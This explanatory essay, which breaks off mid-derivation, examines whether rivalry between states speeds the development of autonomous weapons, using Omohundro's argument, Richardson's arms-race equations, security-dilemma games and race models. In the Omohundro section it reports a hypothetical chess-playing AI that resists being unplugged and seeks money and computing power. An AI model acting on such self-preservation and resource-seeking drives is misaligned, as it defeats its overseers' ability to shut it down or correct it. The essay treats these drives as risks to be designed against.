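# Arms races in military AI: why states match their rivals' robotic weapons, and whether this speeds development

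## Omohundro's argument and what would test it

An arms race is a competition in which two or more rival states build up or improve weapons unusually fast, largely in response to each other. Since at least 2007, writers on robotics have applied the phrase to military robots, meaning uncrewed vehicles, aircraft, vessels and munitions, whether a person steers them remotely or software runs them. Much of the worry is that if each side hurries because the other does, weapons may reach soldiers before anyone knows how they behave.

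Some military robots are autonomous weapons: once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. They need not be intelligent to do this. Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, can tell a tank from a bus and hunt for targets on its own inside a region chosen beforehand, according to a 2014 New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. Definitions of autonomous weapons differ, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the existing ones in a box.

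Any claim about speed depends on the difference between testing a weapon and fielding it, which means putting it into service with forces that can use it. Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, described a 2013 test off Southern California in which an American B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut contact with its operators, selected one of three ships and struck it. The test shows that engineers could build such a missile by then, but not when a navy would field it.

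"Autonomous technology and the greater human good", a 2014 paper by Steve Omohundro, concisely states the argument that rivalry speeds the development of robotic weapons. Omohundro is an AI researcher with a doctorate in physics from Berkeley. He was also a computer science professor at the University of Illinois and co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research there, according to *The ethical implications of artificial intelligence*, a podcast episode about the paper by How Researchers Changed the World. The paper grew out of a talk that Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, says he gave in December 2012 at a conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across many fields.

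The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the paper online in April 2014 and in print in volume 26, issue 3, pages 303 to 315. That special issue opens with Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014). By June 2015, the journal's contents page for the issue showed 17,559 views for Omohundro's article and 2,020 for the next most-viewed article.

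### The steps

Omohundro begins with what a military wants. It wants systems more powerful than its adversary's. That is a relative aim, so no fixed amount of power satisfies it; the adversary can always add more. (A state that arms purely for its own safety can set off the same response, because its new weapons make the rival less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.)

The military also wants to deploy its systems before the adversary does. This makes sense only if there is a first-mover advantage, a military gain for whoever fields a weapon first that shrinks or disappears for those who follow. Omohundro assumes this advantage exists and concludes that arms races can follow, with developers working to a faster schedule "than might otherwise be desired".

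Because drone technology is cheap and easy to obtain, Omohundro expects many states, not just a few great powers, to develop defensive drones against offensive ones, and then better offensive drones to overcome those defenses. In his slides for an October 2014 talk at Stanford, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, he put the number of nations with military drones at 87.

Omohundro (2013) argues that the need for quick decisions pushes robotic weapons toward autonomy. In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, an excerpt from the preprint, he observes that most systems at the time acted in pre-programmed ways and left anything new to a human in the loop. Relying on that human limits how fast a system can respond. A missile defence such as Israel's Iron Dome has very little time to respond, so a designer who wants a faster response has a reason to remove the human from the loop.

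Omohundro's argument involves both how fast a weapon reacts and how soon it enters service, which are easy to confuse. A drone's ability to decide in milliseconds doesn't determine whether it enters service in 2027 or 2030. A military could want very fast reactions and still spend fifteen years on testing to get them. Omohundro's conclusion about schedules therefore depends on militaries wanting to be first, as well as wanting machines that react quickly.

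The official documents on Omohundro's slides support his point about reaction time but little else. A 2010 US Air Force report predicts that autonomous systems will have an advantage over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds". A 2011 Defense Department roadmap for unmanned ground vehicles gives "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. So American planners wanted autonomy, and at least the Air Force wanted it to gain an edge over slower opponents. Neither quotation mentions a deadline or an engineer's concern that one was too short.

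### Where the passage sits in the paper

The paper uses arms races to explain why autonomous systems are coming, but most of the remaining pages are about what carelessly designed ones would do. The publisher's press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), leads with a chess computer that might be a sore loser. It mentions military and economic pressures in one sentence and does not use the words "arms race". Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, noted that most of the press coverage likewise concerned the dangers of uncontrolled AI.

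The main argument does bear on the race, though, because it explains what the missing time would be for. Omohundro asks the reader to imagine designing Iron Dome's control software. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece. The incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software therefore has to weigh expected harm against expected cost, and economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, a number attached to each outcome that says how desirable it is. With lives at stake, designers will want a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, and the excerpts posted with it, set this out formally. Lightly tidied, the best action at time $t$ is

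$$A_t^R=\arg\max_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1},\dots,S_N}U(S_1,\dots,S_N)\,P(S_1,\dots,S_N\mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},A_t,A_{t+1}^R,\dots,A_N^R)$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_N$ are the sensor readings from the first step to the last, $U$ is the utility of that whole sequence, and $P$ is the probability the system assigns to the sequence given its actions. For each possible action, the system averages the utility of everything that might follow, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, and then takes the action with the highest average. Computing this exactly takes on the order of $NS^NA^N$ steps for $S$ possible readings and $A$ possible actions. With ten of each and ten time steps, that is $10^{21}$ steps, so real systems approximate the calculation.

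The trouble comes from the subgoals such a system adopts in pursuing its goal. A robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. So does acquiring more computing power and money, which would help it win. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently powerful system of this type unless its designers write the utility function to counter them.

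Omohundro's remedy is inherently slow. Developers would first build limited systems and prove mathematically that these stay within set bounds, such as running only on specified hardware and shutting down under specified conditions. They would then use these systems to help build and verify more powerful successors. He compares this to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand alone. Tucker (2014), in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, summarized the advice as slowing the design and building of AI systems, and added that the US military was moving in the opposite direction.

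That advice is harder to follow when a state has a rival. Omohundro holds that harmful systems can use their resources more efficiently because they lack the limits that guarantee safety, so a safe system needs more resources to keep up. If he is right, a state that insists on proofs loses both time and capability. But this part of the paper concerns machines far more general than Brimstone. The slides define autonomous systems as ones that act in ways their designers did not plan beforehand, while a missile that matches radar returns to a stored list of tank shapes does what its designers planned. Evidence that states are rushing out simple autonomous weapons would therefore support Omohundro's claim about schedules without showing that anything like the chess robot is coming.

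### Earlier warnings, and a claim that the race had begun

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned of a military robot arms race before Omohundro did. In *Robot wars are a reality*, Sharkey (2007) wrote that "we may soon see a robot arms race that will be difficult to stop". *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008) said that "we are beginning to see" one. He attributed it to falling prices and easier technology, and expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning. This mechanism differs from Omohundro's because cheap parts can put robots into many armies even if none of those armies is watching a rival. Sharkey called for international legislation before it was too late.

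Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Stuart Armstrong (2011) considered a race for a much larger prize. In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems become able to do AI research and rapidly design better successors. A lead of a few months at that point might amount to many technological generations, perhaps enough for a state to disarm nuclear rivals safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of years between competitors are quite normal. The winner would get the benefits while everybody shared the risk of an accident, which gives each competitor a reason to trade safety for speed.

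Shulman and Armstrong did not think this applied to drones. They wrote that automated combat systems do not greatly disrupt the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can deter attack or defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. This is a real problem for Omohundro's second premise. If coming second in drones does a state little harm, it should feel only mild pressure to come first. The premise looks stronger in two cases that Shulman and Armstrong's remark does not cover. One is rivalry between states without nuclear weapons, and the other is a war already under way, in which a few months' lead might decide a campaign.

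By November 2014 Omohundro had gone further than his own paper, telling The New York Times that "an autonomous weapons arms race is already taking place." The article said that Britain, Israel and Norway were already deploying missiles and drones that attack radars, tanks or ships without direct human control. This is weak evidence of an arms race, because these countries are not arming against one another, and a list of countries that own a kind of weapon does not show that any of them bought it in response to a rival. The Stanford slides have the same gap, since they set American swarm boats beside Russian undersea robots without connecting the two programmes. Supporting the claim requires evidence of matching, where one state acquires or develops a weapon because a rival has it or seems to be developing it. Whether there is an AI arms race in that sense is still disputed.

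### Faster than what?

Omohundro's phrase "than might otherwise be desired" compares the schedule with a preference, not with a prediction or with a world in which the competitor does not exist. *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (Omohundro, 2015) restates the argument with the same comparison: pressure for rapid development "may lead to faster deployment than would be otherwise desirable".

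A hypothetical case shows how much these comparisons can differ. In 2020, analysts predict that an army will field an autonomous drone by 2025. The army's engineers want until 2030 to finish their trials, but the government is alarmed by a rival's programme and fields the drone in 2028. Without a rival, parliament would have funded a smaller programme that finished in 2034. The drone therefore arrives two years earlier than its engineers wanted and six years earlier than it would have without a rival. But it also arrives three years later than forecast, so someone who checked only the forecast would conclude that the race had no effect.

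Omohundro's own claim is about preference, and the evidence for it is in test plans, waivers, and the testimony of whoever signed them. A convincing case would include an unfinished trial, an order to field the weapon anyway, and good grounds for thinking that a rival's progress prompted the order. The rival's influence is the hardest part to establish, since officials who want a larger budget also have reason to point to a rival. Omohundro's phrase also leaves open whose preference counts, and a general may welcome a fielding date that alarms the test engineers. The natural reading is that the preferred date is the one the developers or their government would choose if no rival pressed them.

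Testing against forecasts is simpler, because it needs only dated predictions and the dates on which weapons entered service. In February 2013 Omohundro predicted "very powerful autonomous systems" within "the next decade or so", and he cited an Air Force forecast that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems. But his estimate already included military pressure, along with economic pressure and the growth of computing power (he noted that an iPad 2 matched the fastest supercomputer of 1985). A correct forecast of that kind is therefore weak evidence about whether the race sped up development. Even a weapon that enters service earlier than every forecast may have done so because chips became cheaper.

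The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, says that as a general rule arms races "speed up innovation", and adds that this can be good where the innovation is beneficial and not risky. So a race might bring a weapon forward by years and leave its developers entirely content. Nobody can observe how quickly a state would have developed a weapon without its rival, so testing the rule means comparing states that faced strong rivals with similar states that faced weak ones, or running experiments that vary how far ahead the other side appears to be. A slower or weaker rival is a fairer comparison than no rival, because a military with no adversary has little reason to want the weapon.

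## Formal models of why rivals match each other's weapons

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He modeled an arms race as a pair of differential equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the model's place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

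### Richardson's equations

Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of armament of two states, measured for instance by annual military spending. Richardson wrote

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-ax+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-by+h$$

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's armaments grow. The term $ky$ makes the first state arm faster the more weapons the second has, and $k$ sets the strength of that reaction. The term $-ax$ slows this growth, because weapons cost money and people tire of paying for them. The constant $g$ stands for grievance, which makes a state arm even against an unarmed rival, and it is negative if the state feels goodwill. The letters $l$, $b$ and $h$ are the corresponding constants for the second state.

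Setting both rates to zero and solving gives the level at which neither side changes anything:

$$x_0=\frac{bg+kh}{ab-kl},\qquad y_0=\frac{ah+lg}{ab-kl}$$

To see whether the two states would stay there, suppose the second one adds one extra unit. The first state's balance point rises by $k/a$ units, which in turn raises the second state's balance point by $l/b$ times as much. Each round of reactions therefore multiplies the extra unit by $kl/ab$, so the disturbance dies out if $ab>kl$ and grows if $ab<kl$. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a university mathematics lecture, proves the same condition from the rates at which deviations grow or shrink, $\tfrac12\left(-(a+b)\pm\sqrt{(a-b)^2+4kl}\right)$, which are both negative exactly when $ab>kl$.

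If $a=b=1$, $g=h=10$ and $k=l=0.5$, with time in years, the formula gives 20 for each state. Two states that start with nothing follow $x(t)=20(1-e^{-0.5t})$ and reach 19.9 within ten years. If neither reacted to the other, each would level off at 10, so matching doubles the level in this case, but arming still levels off. If the reaction strength rises to $k=l=1.2$ while the grievances and costs stay the same, the formula gives $-50$, which no state can reach by arming. The two states then follow $x(t)=50(e^{0.2t}-1)$, which reaches 319 after ten years and 2,680 after twenty, and grows without limit.

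Even goodwill may not prevent a race. With $k=l=1.2$ and $g=h=-10$, the balance point is 50 each. Two equally armed states that start slightly above it will race, although neither has a grievance. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression is defensiveness of this kind.

Richardson tried the model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. If the two sides are alike, adding their equations gives a straight-line relationship between this total and its yearly increase. The budgets fit such a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, which means $k$ exceeded $a$ by that amount and the system was unstable. But the plot has only four points, and many other processes would also make budgets grow faster as they get bigger.

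Omohundro's first premise was that a military wants to be stronger than its adversary, which sounds more like a reaction to the gap between the two sides than to the rival's total. Richardson also considered this kind of reaction. If it is $K(y-x)$, the system is always stable, because a state that only wants to draw level stops once it has. But if each state aims at $m$ times what its rival has, the reaction becomes $K(my-x)$, and a race between two identical states grows without limit once $K(m-1)>a$. With $K=1$ and $a=0.2$, the race is stable if each state wants a lead of 10 per cent, but grows without limit if each wants 50 per cent. Omohundro's premise can therefore produce a runaway race, but only if the militaries want a lead large enough to outweigh the restraint of cost.

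Smith notes that an arms race among three countries may be unstable even if every pair would be stable alone. If three states each have a brake of 1 and react to each rival with strength 0.6, any two of them alone would settle down, because 0.6 is less than the brake. When all three compete, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is more than the brake. Omohundro expected many states to develop drones, so the race he described could be unstable even if no pair of states is especially hostile.

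The model mainly lacks foresight and choice. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His governments don't consider how the rival will respond, weigh a treaty against buying weapons, or decide to go to war. According to the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, he left these out deliberately, to get a crude but workable model that others could refine. Smith objects that the model is vague, because the constant $a$ might measure fatigue, the speed at which a state moves towards a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and the equation would look the same. The model also doesn't include when weapons are invented or fielded, so a state whose $x$ is rising fast might be buying thousands of drones of a ten-year-old design. Analysing speed and safety requires a different family of models.

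### Two games

Game theory instead treats arming as a choice. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to arm or hold off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds off | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds off, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding off. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding off. Arming is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both arm and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both held off. Neither state has made a mistake, and knowing that B will hold off would not change A's choice, because A could then gain an advantage by arming.

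Swapping the 3s and 4s produces the other game:

| Stag hunt | B holds off | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), used it to show that states may fail to cooperate even when they all want to keep things as they are, because no authority above them can enforce a promise and cooperating alone can be disastrous. In this game, A does best to hold off if B does. If A thinks B will hold off with probability $p$, holding off is worth $4p+(1-p)$ to A and arming is worth $3p+2(1-p)$, so A should hold off whenever $p$ is above one half, and it arms only if it doubts that B will hold off.

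The two games have different remedies. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. Inspections, open budgets or a credible public promise may raise $p$ above one half, and then neither side has a reason to break the arrangement. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help unless something also removes the gain from cheating. A penalty larger than the 1 point that a cheat gains could do this, and so could repetition. If the game recurs every year and restraint ends for good once somebody cheats, a cheat gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every year after, instead of 3 every year. Any state that values next year at least half as much as this year then does at least as well by showing restraint.

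That calculation applies only if the victim notices the cheating within a year. If noticing takes four years, the cheating state receives the payoff of 4 in each of those years, and restraint is the better choice only for states that value next year's payoff at 84 per cent or more of this year's. A ban on something hard to observe therefore needs much more patient governments than a ban on something visible in satellite photographs.

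The right game for modelling military robots depends largely on Omohundro's other premise, the first-mover advantage. If being the only state with autonomous drones is worth more than mutual restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Shulman and Armstrong, however, remark that lagging slightly in combat robots does little harm to a leading military. That would make arming alone less valuable and holding off alone less dangerous, and for a nuclear power both changes favour restraint.

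### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning roughly whether it is easier to take territory and destroy forces or to protect them. The other is whether a state's preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack.

The situation is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. A state that wants only safety then has to buy what an aggressor would buy, and each side has reason to strike early. If attack has the advantage but the weapons are distinguishable, peaceful states can at least identify an aggressor and arm in time. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, both states can often be safe at once because a unit of arms protects its owner more than it threatens the neighbour.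 The situation is safest when defence has the advantage and the weapons are distinguishable, because a peaceful state can buy obviously defensive arms without alarming others.

The second variable, whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence, is hard to judge for drones, because the same small aircraft can find targets for artillery, watch a border or carry a bomb. Range and basing give some information. An interceptor that flies ten kilometres from a fixed launcher threatens a neighbour's cities much less than a drone that flies a thousand. Scholars disagree about the first variable, whether drones favour attack or defence. Some argue that they favour attack because stopping a cheap weapon can cost far more than launching it, as in Omohundro's Iron Dome example, and because drones risk fewer of the attacker's own people. However, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*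 (Wilmes, 2023) cites work arguing that drones have not shifted the balance towards attack. Cheap drones can also help a defender by making it dangerous to move tanks across open ground.

Software is even harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A program that recognises tanks can be used to attack or to defend, and an update can turn a surveillance system into a targeting system without any visible change. Offensive and defensive uses of autonomy are therefore probably indistinguishable, whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis's argument then implies that even peaceful states will have trouble showing that they are peaceful.

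### Doubt about motives and weapons

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to study how states' doubts about each other's motives reinforce themselves. States treat a rival's weapons purchases as evidence of its motives, but both frightened and greedy states buy weapons.

In the stag hunt above, a single purchase can be enough to make a government arm. For example, a government might think that, of 100 possible rivals, 20 are aggressive and will certainly buy a new drone, while the other 80 want only safety, though one in four of them will buy it out of fear. The chance of restraint is 60 per cent, so the government holds off. Then the rival buys the drone. Forty of the 100 would have done so, 20 of them aggressive, so the probability that the rival is aggressive rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If fearful rivals still hold off three times in four, the chance of future restraint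 is now 37.5 per cent, and the government arms. Its rival, which may well have bought the drone out of fear, sees this and reasons the same way.

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed that fear can produce an arms race even before anyone has bought weapons. In their 2004 model, each government knows how strongly it is inclined to arm but not how strongly its rival is. Suppose 10 governments in 100 will arm whatever happens, and another 10 would hold off only if they were 95 per cent sure that their rival would too. They can be at most 90 per cent sure, so they arm. The next 10 need to be 85 per cent sure but can now be at most 80 per cent sure, so they arm as well. If inclinations are spread evenly in this way, the same reasoning applies to each remaining group, and all 100 arm although 90 of them would have preferred mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström also found that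 when governments that always arm are rare enough, exchanging unenforceable messages beforehand can bring the probability of a race close to zero.

Doubts about a rival's capability have a similar effect, as Richardson's equations illustrate. If $a=b=1$, $g=h=10$ and $k=l=0.9$, the two states' arsenals settle at 100 each. But if both states overestimate the other's weapons by 25 per cent, they react as though $k$ and $l$ were 1.125, and both arsenals grow without limit.

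Errors of this size seem quite likely for autonomous weapons. Wilmes points out that inspectors cannot count autonomy the way they count nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators could agree to eliminate a class of missiles and then check that the missiles were gone. But a military will not hand over its source code, and its plans for using an autonomous system will usually be secret. One drone with good software may be as effective as ten with bad software, and they look the same from above. Civilian drones make verification harder still, because a state that honestly limits the autonomy of its army's drones may have a delivery company whose drones exceed the limit.

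A state can also create these doubts on purpose. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2021) explains when a military benefits from revealing a capability and when it should hide it. Hiding makes sense if the rival could counter the capability quickly and cheaply, which is why states closely guard code-breaking and electronic warfare. A state has more reason to reveal a capability if the rival considers it important and would need years and a lot of money to counter it, especially if the first state already has its next step ready. The United States revealed its F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had no easy response to them. China long concealed new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted reaction, but in 2015 it paraded two new missiles, the DF-21D and the DF-26.

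By these criteria, a state would do well to hide a target-recognition program that a rival could fool with cheap decoys, but it might benefit from showing a large drone force that obliges the rival to rebuild its air defences. Mahnken also suggests that the United States could reveal technological dead ends, or hint at capabilities that don't exist, so that competitors waste money in response. He lists advances in autonomy among the disclosures that might provoke a costly reaction. A rival may therefore hurry to match a weapon that nobody has built, so historians studying whether states matched each other's weapons have to find out what each government believed its rival had, as well as what the rival actually had.

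### Arming as the rational choice

Charles Glaser, a political scientist, accepts that many arms races have been wasteful or worse, but argues that a state seeking only security can have good reasons to enter one. Arming can be the best available policy when attack has the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when a state loses its lead because new technology makes its weapons obsolete. The last condition would apply to a navy with superior crewed ships if cheap robotic boats could sink them.

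Arming can also deter. If a rival would gain 10 from a successful attack, lose 4 in fighting it, and have a 60 per cent chance of success, attacking is worth $0.6\times10-4=2$, so it attacks. If the defender builds a drone force that cuts that chance to 30 per cent, attacking is worth $-1$, and the rival does not attack. A defender that held off arming in the hope of calming this rival would have been attacked. Officials commonly reason this way. In 2015 Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said that letting American technical superiority erode too far would "undermine our conventional deterrence" (quoted in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*).

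Whether Glaser's view or the spiral of fear fits a case depends on the rival. Drones deter a greedy state but alarm one that is already afraid, and the government buying them often can't tell which kind it faces. Glaser's argument also affects what counts as faster than desired. A government that would have to arm anyway, because its neighbor is a real aggressor, may welcome any speedup in development.

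### A simulated race for autonomy

Wilmes's master's thesis for Delft University of Technology, done at the Dutch research organisation TNO, applies the Richardson tradition directly to autonomous weapons. It uses a computer model of two fictitious nations, a leader and a challenger, over 30 years. The leader starts with the larger economy and 1,000 to 5,000 autonomous systems. The challenger starts with 100 to 1,500 and a faster-growing economy. Each nation estimates the other's stock, with an error of up to 25 per cent, and multiplies it by a desired margin of superiority to set a target. After a delay, it buys systems to move towards that target, and it raises its defence budget if the money runs out. Wilmes also assumes that the leader has stricter ethical standards and so assigns 0.5 to 10 operators to each system, compared with 0.01 to 2 for the challenger.

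She ran the model 5,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges and counted a race whenever either nation's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than 50 per cent within five years. About 40 per cent of the runs produced a race, and in 79 per cent of those both nations were racing. Races were more likely when both nations reacted quickly, when the challenger began with weak forces, when the leader already spent heavily on autonomy, and when the challenger's AI improved quickly. Typically, the challenger first tried to close the gap in numbers, and the race accelerated when the challenger matched or overtook the leader in quality.

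Wilmes made every value in her ranges equally likely, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often real states would race. In two-thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46 per cent of its economy on defence, and she warns against treating such figures as real.

Wilmes concludes that the leader should stay out of a race. She scored each nation at year 30 by multiplying the number of its systems by their effectiveness. The leader scored higher than the challenger in 50 per cent of the runs without a race, but in only 22 per cent of those in which both nations raced. This comparison doesn't show that staying out would help the leader, because the two groups of runs began from different conditions. Races tend to happen where the challenger's AI improves quickly, which would hurt the leader whether or not it raced. Wilmes didn't rerun each scenario with the leader forbidden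 to respond, which would have been a proper test. Her assumption about operators also gives the challenger more machines for the same money, which accounts for some of the leader's defeats.

She did test some policies by rerunning the model with new rules:

| Policy | Runs with a race | Leader ahead, in races | Leader ahead, without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% |
| Cap on autonomy from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
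| Cap halfway through | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Cap once either nation passes the limit | 32% | 10% | 48% |
| Leader denies challenger funds, parts and experts | 10% | 87% | 85% |

Under the cap, a machine can act on its own suggestions only after a human approves them. The cap reduces the number of races in all three versions, although some of Wilmes's discussion describes more races with a cap than without one. In the remaining races, the nations compete on numbers of weapons because neither can rely on better software. Denial looks much more effective for the leader, and when both nations practise it there are no races. But Wilmes assumes that every attempt at denial succeeds and costs nothing, even though she mentions that Dutch chips have turned up in Iranian drones despite sanctions.

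In Wilmes's model, each nation's AI technology improves along a preset curve, however fierce the race becomes. Rivalry can therefore increase what the nations buy without speeding up invention, so the model cannot test Omohundro's claim about speed. Wilmes also builds the reaction to the rival into the rules, so the model shows what would happen if states matched their rivals but provides no evidence that they do.

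### Causes at home

Some scholars think states mostly don't build weapons in response to their rivals. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who wrote in 1990 that research on how particular weapons came about had left this action-reaction scheme "highly dubious, if not completely false". On this account, the pressure to arm comes from inside each country. Contractors want orders. The army, navy and air force each want the weapon that will make them indispensable, and they watch one another as closely as they watch any foreign power. Analysts whose job is to look for threats will keep finding them, and they are rewarded more for warning of a gap than for reporting that there isn't one. Voters who dislike casualties give politicians a reason to pay for robots even when no rival has any.

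The trouble is that both explanations can produce the same figures. In the runaway example above, the two states stay equal, so $y=x$ and the equation for each reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=1.2x-x+10=0.2x+10$$

A state that ignores its rival completely could also follow the equation $dx/dt=0.2x+10$. Its contractors and services might gain influence as the budget grows, and so add 20 per cent of the budget plus 10 each year. The budgets of two such states would follow exactly the same curve as those of Richardson's states, so nobody could tell from the budgets that neither state was reacting to the other. Smith adds that two states' budgets might also grow in step because both states are reacting to a third.

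A change that affects only one side can help show whether a state is reacting to its rival or driven from within. Suppose both states have reached 319 after ten years and one of them suddenly disarms for good. If the other reacts to its rival, it now follows $dx/dt=-x+10$ and falls to about 124 within a year. If it is driven from within, it continues to about 401. A real budget would not fall so fast, but the test depends on the direction of the change. The same reasoning applies when a government learns that its rival has half as many drones as it thought. If the government's own programme continues unchanged, the rival was probably not the cause.

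The Soviet collapse was close to such an experiment. The United States then cut its standing forces by about a third, as a reaction model predicts. But its spending on defence research dipped only to Cold War levels, never falling below about $55 billion a year in constant dollars. That favours the domestic explanation for research spending, though a government might also keep funding research as insurance against a future rival.

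The timing and design of a weapons programme also help show whether a state is matching a rival, though statistical tests of reaction capture them only partly. Matching should begin after the government learns of the rival's weapon, and it should produce either a copy or something designed to defeat that weapon. A programme driven by domestic interests is more likely to have begun earlier under another justification and to suit the service that sponsors it. Defense One's essay, for example, argues that competitors will want AI-assisted forces if the United States gets them, but concedes that they already do. If they wanted such forces before the United States made progress, that progress may have made the demand more urgent but did not create it.

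The two causes can also work together. A contractor's warning about a foreign drone is more persuasive if the drone exists, but even a real drone may prompt little spending if no military service wants to operate a weapon to counter it. In Richardson's terms, domestic politics may help determine $k$, how strongly a state reacts to its rival. Two states facing the same rival could then respond very differently, and evidence that contractors lobbied for a weapon would not rule out the rival as a cause.

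## Formal models of how a race changes speed and caution

Economists who study patents have models that, unlike Richardson's equations, include the date an invention arrives. Glenn Loury (1979) and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) modeled firms competing for a single invention, with the prize going to the first to succeed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place these among the early models that relate market structure to the speed of research through a single choice, how much to invest.

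### How a rival changes the date

Suppose a state working alone would succeed in developing a weapon at a constant rate of 10 per cent a year. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so the state expects its weapon after 10 years. If a rival starts an identical but independent project, the two rates add up to 20 per cent, and the first success comes after 5 years on average. If each state then works harder and raises its own rate by half, to 15 per cent, the total is 30 per cent and the average wait for the first success falls to 3.3 years.

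The race in this example is three times as fast as the lone project. Adding the rival doubles the speed, and the extra effort multiplies it by 1.5. The number of years each saves depends on which comes first. Adding the rival first saves 5 years, and the extra effort then saves 1.7. If the lone state makes the extra effort first, it finishes in 6.7 years, a saving of 3.3, and adding the rival then saves another 3.3.

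Only the extra effort is a reaction to the rival. Having two projects would make the first weapon likely to arrive sooner even if the two states didn't know about each other, or if one state paid for both teams. It doesn't change how long either state should expect its own project to take. At ordinary effort, each project still takes 10 years on average, and the slower of the two takes an average of 15. The early arrival of a first weapon is therefore poor evidence that any state sped up its work.

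Whether a rival makes a developer work harder depends partly on when the developer pays. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole budget at the start. As more firms join, each invests less because it is more likely to lose its money to a rival that finishes first, though the first success still tends to come sooner. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one wins, and each spends faster when it has more competitors. A weapons programme with a yearly budget is closer to Lee and Wilde's model, and one that must build a factory before it can begin is closer to Loury's. But no patent prevents the second state from fielding the same drone, so a military usually loses less by finishing second than these firms do. The models fit best where the first mover has a large advantage.

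Rivalry can also slow work down. If two teams keep secrets that would have helped both, and this halves each team's yearly success rate to 5 per cent, the first success takes 10 years on average, the same as with one team. Splitting a fixed supply of engineers between two projects that repeat each other's experiments could have the same result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013) replies in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so secrecy reduces speed as well as safety. He can't tell which effect is larger.

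A state that has fallen far behind may also give up. Fudenberg and Koh trace this idea to models from the 1980s in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. If one of the two hard-working states above drops out and the other returns to its ordinary effort, the expected wait for the next success rises from 3.3 years to 10. Development should therefore be faster in a close race than in a lopsided one.

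### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e=0$ a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

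Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by going below $s-D$. If it undercuts by the smallest possible margin, its AI works with a probability of almost $s-D$, which is also its expected payoff. If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability $s$, which is worth $s(1-e)$ to the follower. Conceding is at least as good when

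$$s(1-e)\ge s-D,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s\le \frac{D}{e}$$

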